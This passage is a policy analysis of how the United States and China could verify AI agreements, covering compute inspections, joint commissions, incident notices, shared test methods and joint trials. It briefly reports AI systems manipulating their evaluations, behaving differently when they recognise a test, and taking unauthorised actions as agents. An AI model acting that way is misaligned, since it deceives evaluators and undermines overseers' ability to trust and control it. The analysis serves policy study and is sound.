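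The American companies hold the best evidence, their records of who sent which queries. A flood of requests from disguised accounts is consistent with deliberate copying, but some of it might come from resellers who serve Chinese customers shut out by the terms of use. The content of the queries could help distinguish the two, because someone building a training set covers subjects systematically, unlike ordinary customers. An outside examiner could check a random sample of the logs against the accounts that paid for the queries, but the companies would have to expose customer data and some of their detection methods. So far the accuser has also judged the evidence, and Beijing has drawn its own conclusion from the same published summary.

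The dispute hasn't stopped the AI dialogue. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group says the two governments could take up distillation at later meetings. Distillation would be a useful trial for a joint procedure because the evidence is commercial and the answer wouldn't affect either country's missiles.

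### Each government decides for itself

Unless negotiators arrange something else, each government will judge the other's compliance. It can use secret intelligence without showing it to anyone and respond as soon as it decides. This arrangement also fits Washington's objection to global governance of AI. But it does not narrow the gap between 49 and 95 percent, and a government that wants to leave an agreement can always decide that doubtful evidence is sufficient.

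Separating analysis from decision inside each government helps a little. Coats noted that American intelligence agencies analyse a rival's activities, while policy officials from several departments decide whether the rival has complied. Before those officials decide, the agencies could publish their error rates and the innocent explanations they considered. Allies and legislators could then check the verdict against what the agencies published, even if the rival believed none of it.

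### A joint commission

A joint commission would let the two governments argue over rules and measurements before either accused the other. It could decide when a second training job that starts from finished weights counts as part of the first, or how far results recomputed on Huawei chips may differ from the originals produced on Nvidia chips. Such rules would resemble the launcher procedures that the Standing Consultative Commission completed in about a year. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that designated contacts and agreed classes of incident would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. A commission would be a natural place to maintain both.

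A joint commission would handle a serious charge badly. The Krasnoyarsk dispute lasted six years, and in Gan's model, a pause loses eight months if governments take two months to argue over a finding. A deadline would help. If the commissioners hadn't agreed on an explanation within, say, fourteen days, either side could demand a visit or suspend some of its own obligations. The two governments also have to be able to reach each other quickly. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

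### A secretariat with agreed triggers

Daley proposes a technical secretariat that the two governments would run together. Its staff would check limited records of what the chips had done against a count of the chips and other evidence. If something pointed to a violation, they could ask for a visit under managed access. The parties would define beforehand what counts as a significant breach and agree on graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or a suspension of access to each other's markets.

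If the two governments agree on a trigger beforehand, their first argument will be about whether a reading passed a set number, which is much easier to settle than whether a country is cheating. If passing that number automatically leads to a visit, neither government has to accuse the other to get one. Countries have avoided challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, probably in part because requesting one amounts to a public accusation.

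Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two countries agree on warning signs that would require specified work to slow or pause. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering. Her list includes unusual growth in chip use, which inspectors can measure, and increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their evaluations. Two laboratories could disagree for months about whether an attempt was sophisticated, so the second sign would make a poor automatic trigger, although it might be a good reason to call a meeting.

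The follow-up visit also has to be much more reliable than the alarm that caused it. Suppose inspectors respond to the alarm in Guizhou and find nothing, and their visit, like the alarm, catches 90 percent of cheating and has a 5 percent false alarm rate. Washington's suspicion falls only from 95 percent to 65, and Beijing's falls from 49 percent to 9, so they still disagree about whether the site is probably cheating. To bring Washington below 20 percent, the visit would have to catch about 98.7 percent of cheating. That rate could be reached in a building like the one in Texas, where four random checks of the records would find a disguised run 99 percent of the time, as long as the records covered all the chips and each check recognised a false record.

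The secretariat would still need a way to report disagreements among its own staff. Half of them would presumably be American and half Chinese, and a vote that split by nationality would settle nothing. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both governments assess sensitive tests, keeping its methods secret but publishing its conclusions and margins of error. Publishing the dissenting reasons as well would avoid the trouble the OPCW had over Douma. The panel could also include a few specialists from third countries to help it get closer to a majority, though each government would want a veto over who was chosen.

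All of this works for declared sites, where both sides have agreed on the instruments. A hidden data centre sends the secretariat no readings, so the first sign of it will probably be a satellite image, an intercepted call or an informant, and the government that has this evidence may be unable to show it to anyone. The United States had this problem with Russia's 9M729 missile. A small yearly quota of visits that need no stated reason would let a government act on such evidence without revealing its source. Washington and Moscow spent years negotiating a similar quota for unexplained tremors but never agreed on a number. At their closest, Moscow offered three visits a year and Washington wanted seven.

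## What each government has let others see, and what is proposed next

The United States and China have never had an agreement that lets either inspect the other's weapons, so the best guide to what they might accept is what each has shown other countries and international bodies. That record doesn't always match what their officials say.

### What China has opened and what it has kept closed

China has let international inspectors into many chemical plants and a few civilian nuclear sites. It was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and the OPCW has since carried out hundreds of inspections there. Inspectors also visit places where the Japanese army abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War, which gives Beijing its own reason to want inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections, but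 China offered the IAEA a list of civilian nuclear sites to choose from under an agreement that took effect in 1989. China can remove sites from that list.

China has been less open where information has become more sensitive. In 1997, it and eight other countries agreed to report their civilian plutonium stocks every year. As of 2025, the latest figure China had published was for the end of 2016. At about the time the reports stopped, it began building a fast reactor, a type that can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. This shows that a voluntary declaration can end just when rivals most want to see it, though the timing doesn't prove why China stopped reporting.

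China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and agreed to host eleven monitoring stations and a laboratory, but it has not ratified the treaty. The treaty's organisation certified the first Chinese station only in December 2016. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a small secret nuclear test in June 2020 and of muffling such tests underground. China denied it, and the organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Nobody could demand an on-site inspection, because the treaty allows them only after it enters into force, which requires both the United States and China to ratify it.

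Beijing has been much less willing to discuss its nuclear forces. In July 2020 its chief arms control official, Fu Cong, said that China would gladly join talks with the United States and Russia if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level. In July 2024 Beijing suspended its arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Pentagon projects that China will have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, according to Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026). New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each. China's argument is partly about fairness, but a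 small arsenal also depends more on secrecy, because an enemy that knew where every missile was might hope to destroy them all in a first strike.

Still, China doesn't reject military inspection on principle. In 1997 it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit troops within 100 kilometres of their shared borders and to allow inspections to verify the limits. In 2009 China and Russia agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. China had good relations with the neighbours involved, and neither agreement exposed its nuclear missile bases.

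A commercial data centre is more like a chemical plant than a missile base, so China's record is fair evidence that it could accept international staff at declared commercial sites, under rules that applied equally to everyone. Whether China would accept American inspectors, or inspections of military data centres, is harder to judge from that record. The record may also overstate China's willingness, because China had already given up chemical weapons when the inspectors arrived, and it does not want to give up advanced AI.

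### American inspections and American exits

The United States has let Soviet and Russian inspectors examine its nuclear forces. Soviet inspectors lived beside a missile plant in Utah under the INF Treaty, and New START allowed each side up to eighteen inspections a year. The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START when the pandemic halted them in March 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data. *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) notes that New START expired in February 2026 with no successor involving China.

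Washington has also left or rejected agreements for reasons that often had little to do with cheating. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences that the treaty forbade. In 1999 the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty by 51 votes to 48. Some senators doubted the monitoring, while others worried about maintaining American warheads without tests. Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. He objected to the terms, so better evidence of compliance could hardly have saved the deal.

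These exits probably matter more to Beijing than the American record of accepting inspectors. If a later U.S. president abandoned an AI agreement, China could stop supplying new information, but Washington would keep any inventory of Chinese chips it had already received and would no longer be bound by the agreement's limits.

The first official US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says this was mainly because generalist diplomats and White House security officials staffed it, rather than institutions with both technical skill and authority over advanced models.

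Trump, Xi and Putin did agree on a statement about nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to Ozimek, the texts published by the three governments differed mainly in the order of the names. Agreement was probably easier than in the September AI talks because the declaration requires nothing that anyone could check. The Korea Times reports that it has no timetable and that Putin acknowledged nobody would have to comply with it.

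Bessent said there had also been "very robust discussion" of how to contain the growth of nuclear weapons, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). But Beijing may not see denuclearisation as a shared goal. After Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Foreign Minister Wang Yi on 11 November, the American account of the call mentioned denuclearisation but the Chinese account didn't, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

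### What officials say about openness and speed

Bessent is the main American advocate of the dialogue, but he also wants the United States to win the AI race. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that he warned in early September that "nothing else would matter" if China won. In his November speech he paired the exchange of testing practices with a warning to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. Ten days later he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times.

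Trump's statements are harder to reconcile. On 14 September he called fears of AI taking over "a hoax" and said that the United States must beat China, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. He has also said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reports. Yet in November he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may mean rules that wouldn't slow American companies, but such rules would need little verification.

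The American record on transparency is also mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their advanced models. But according to Asia Society, officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause publishing its evaluations, three months before Bessent spoke of moving towards "more transparency".

The Chinese foreign ministry has answered calls for a slowdown without accepting or rejecting a limit. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Two days later the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed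 Global Times was blunter, saying in an editorial that Amodei's true aim was to "curb China's AI development", according to Mint.

Guo gave a fuller answer on 15 September, calling for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and pointing to a Chinese safety framework published the day before, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He was describing how China regulates its own companies, and he didn't offer to let foreigners check.

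### Scholars who would start with proof

Some Chinese scholars go further than their government. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University, argues that cooperation should come before rebuilding trust, contrary to the usual advice. The Cold War powers monitored each other because they lacked trust, and Dong thinks the United States and China could do the same. Dong wants tests that third parties can repeat and records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, in a form that would expose tampering but keep the model's weights and data secret.

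Dong also says the Chinese have reason to distrust the present arrangements because American institutions write most of the standards for judging American models. Dong thinks terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools for protecting American firms and justifying export controls. Beijing would therefore not accept an American promise backed by an American test as proof, and a Chinese pledge without outside checks would not reassure Washington. Dong proposes joint design and continuous monitoring, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. However, the examples concern the safety of particular models, and a test can show that a model is safe to release without showing how much compute went into it.

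The joint paper that Shih and colleagues published in November takes a similar approach. It presents verification as a way to widen the range of risks on which the two countries could cooperate, and it discusses how they could research methods that both would trust. It aims to help them prepare for more capable systems, which may need more ambitious measures. Chinese and Western specialists wrote it together, which shows that they can discuss verification in common terms, but the paper doesn't commit either government to anything.

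Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, is more sceptical. He says the United States has an advantage in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation, according to VOA. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would also start with dialogue, with each country explaining how it sees the dangers and what it can do about them at home. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) makes a modest proposal called "AI safety in parallel".

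### Would better evidence change anything?

McGuire's point leads to a serious objection to the whole project. If Washington expects to stay ahead and Beijing expects to catch up, each may prefer racing to accepting a limit, even one that inspectors could check well. The nuclear record partly supports this. Underground testing went on for decades after seismologists could meet Washington's 1963 standard, and the Iran deal collapsed despite good inspection reports.

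How far the objection reaches depends on what each government wants. Suppose that a government would gain *a* from mutual restraint, compared with pressing ahead while its rival holds back. It would lose *b* by holding back alone, compared with a race between both. Restraint is the better choice if its confidence that the rival is complying is above

*b* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

In the opening example of mutual restraint, *a* was 1 and *b* was 4, which gives a threshold of 80 percent. If the government cares less about restraint and *a* is only 0.25, the threshold rises to 94 percent. A government that only mildly wants a limit therefore needs much better proof before it will accept one, so reluctance makes poor evidence a bigger obstacle.

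If *a* is negative, the government is the harder case because it complies only if it expects to be caught cheating. It might still sign an agreement if it preferred mutual restraint to a race. Better evidence is useless only when a government prefers the race. A government confident of winning might well prefer it, and both governments can be confident at the same time.

Public statements don't show whether a government rejects a limit or wants one but doubts that anyone could check it. A government in either position would promise to win the AI race, so the promise is weak evidence that it doesn't want a limit. Outsiders would learn more from whether the two governments fund the development of ways to check. The agenda announced so far includes an exchange on testing models but no joint work on verification.

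Barnett makes the main argument on the other side, which is that almost any lasting restraint needs verification because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. This holds even if leaders sincerely want restraint. On this argument, verification is necessary for a limit but may not be enough to produce one.

Barnett also describes a crude method for states that don't trust any monitoring of working chips, in which they switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the machines have no power. This partly supports the sceptics, since two sufficiently frightened governments could have good proof for their declared sites almost at once, without new technology. But they would lose all the income and services the chips provide. Better instruments would let permitted work continue, so governments would lose less under a limit and have a reason to want one before they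 are that frightened. This seems the best reply to the objection, because it doesn't require anyone in Washington or Beijing to want a limit today.

Timing is also a problem, because an accident could change leaders' minds in a week, whereas Harack and colleagues think that verification of data centres needs about five years of serious work. American opinion is already divided. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. VOA reports that in November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

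IFP considers the risks uncertain but thinks preparation is worthwhile. It recommends that CAISI and industry lead a consortium to develop verification tools, set up hardware for testing them and build one fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. But the same plan includes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead and gain time and leverage. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether the new tools were meant to check both countries or only China.

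Asia Society offers a different explanation for slow progress, the "expertise-authority gap". CAISI can test a model but can't stop its release, while the security agencies have more authority but are less well equipped to judge models. Beijing has no clearly empowered body to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Even if both leaders were willing, they might therefore have no officials who could both interpret unclear evidence and commit the state to a response. The gap helps explain why dialogues stall after leaders announce them, but it explains less well why neither leader has proposed a limit, since governments can create an office when they want one.

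### Incident notices

An incident notice would reveal that a company had lost control of a system, how long it took to detect this, and perhaps what weakness the system had exploited. An American notice would often reveal less, because some American incidents are already public. Dong's article begins with a British government report of 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. According to VOA, Paul Triolo, the consultant who suggested a trigger for notices, thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. A first notice could give only the time, the systems affected and whether the agent was still running. The technical details could follow once the company had repaired the weakness.

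IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with technical subgroups, a phased start and a review after each incident. It would adapt the format of the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air. Political disputes can interrupt such talks. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and didn't resume them until 2024. Notices of single events may be more likely to continue during disputes. In September 2024 China warned the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific, two months after suspending arms control talks.

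### Shared test methods

Sharing test methods could expose what each government's experts know. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The benchmark for dangerous hacking skills is classified because the thresholds could reveal what American agencies can do in attack and defence. The incident channel is likely to cover hacking by AI agents, but tests in that area would be among the hardest to compare.

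Asia Society suspects that misuse of AI for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons would be an easier place to start, since neither government wants others to learn how to make such weapons. The two governments could compare how they choose testers, score answers and measure error without exchanging the dangerous test questions.

The two sides would start from unequal positions. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so American evaluators can already test those models without permission. The leading American models are mostly closed, so Beijing would have to rely on American reports or persuade Washington to let a third party run the tests. Dong's complaint about American standards suggests that Beijing would press for a third party. Washington would then have to allow outside access to models that are now closed, while China would give up less.

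### Lists of data centres

Satellites can already find large data centres, so exchanging their locations would mainly confirm which buildings house AI chips. China would probably reveal more than the United States, because building permits and company documents already expose many American sites. But leaving chip counts off the list would make it less useful to Washington for tracing smuggled chips.

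India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, even after their fighting in May 2025, under an agreement not to attack those sites. The agreement doesn't limit either country's nuclear programme or allow inspections, but the promise not to attack gives each side a reason to list its sites. An exchange of data centre lists might need a similar promise that also covers cyberattacks, because each side could otherwise use the other's list to choose targets.

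Each side could partly check the other's list against its own intelligence. If Washington had independently identified 50 large Chinese sites, and 45 of them appeared on a Chinese list of 90, the list would seem to include about 90 percent of such sites, which implies a total of about 100. This estimate assumes that the sites Washington knew about were typical. If Beijing had omitted the best-hidden ones, the true total would be higher. Asking about the five missing sites would also reveal that Washington knew about them.

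### Joint trials

A joint verification trial could reveal very little about either country's real work. Engineers could build a small cluster for the trial and train a published model on public data. Both countries could start with Nvidia's H200, which researchers already measured in the 2026 power-sensor experiments on single chips. Washington allows H200 sales to China under licence, according to The Straits Times. The two countries would later need to add Chinese chips, which would expose how efficient those chips are. Both sides would also learn how to fool the instruments, but it is better to learn this before signing an agreement.

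In the 1990s, American weapons laboratories worked with Chinese nuclear scientists on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and in July 1998 they demonstrated the equipment together in Beijing. The programme ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs, even though both governments wanted to protect nuclear material.

*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, one of the American laboratories in that programme, suggests that Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center help run unofficial talks among technical experts. Congress might see this as a new spying risk, and Beijing might distrust a weapons laboratory as host. Dong would include scientists from Europe and Singapore, and holding a trial in either place would ease both worries. The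 two governments would still have to agree in advance on which chips could be sent there, what the engineers could take home and who could publish the results.
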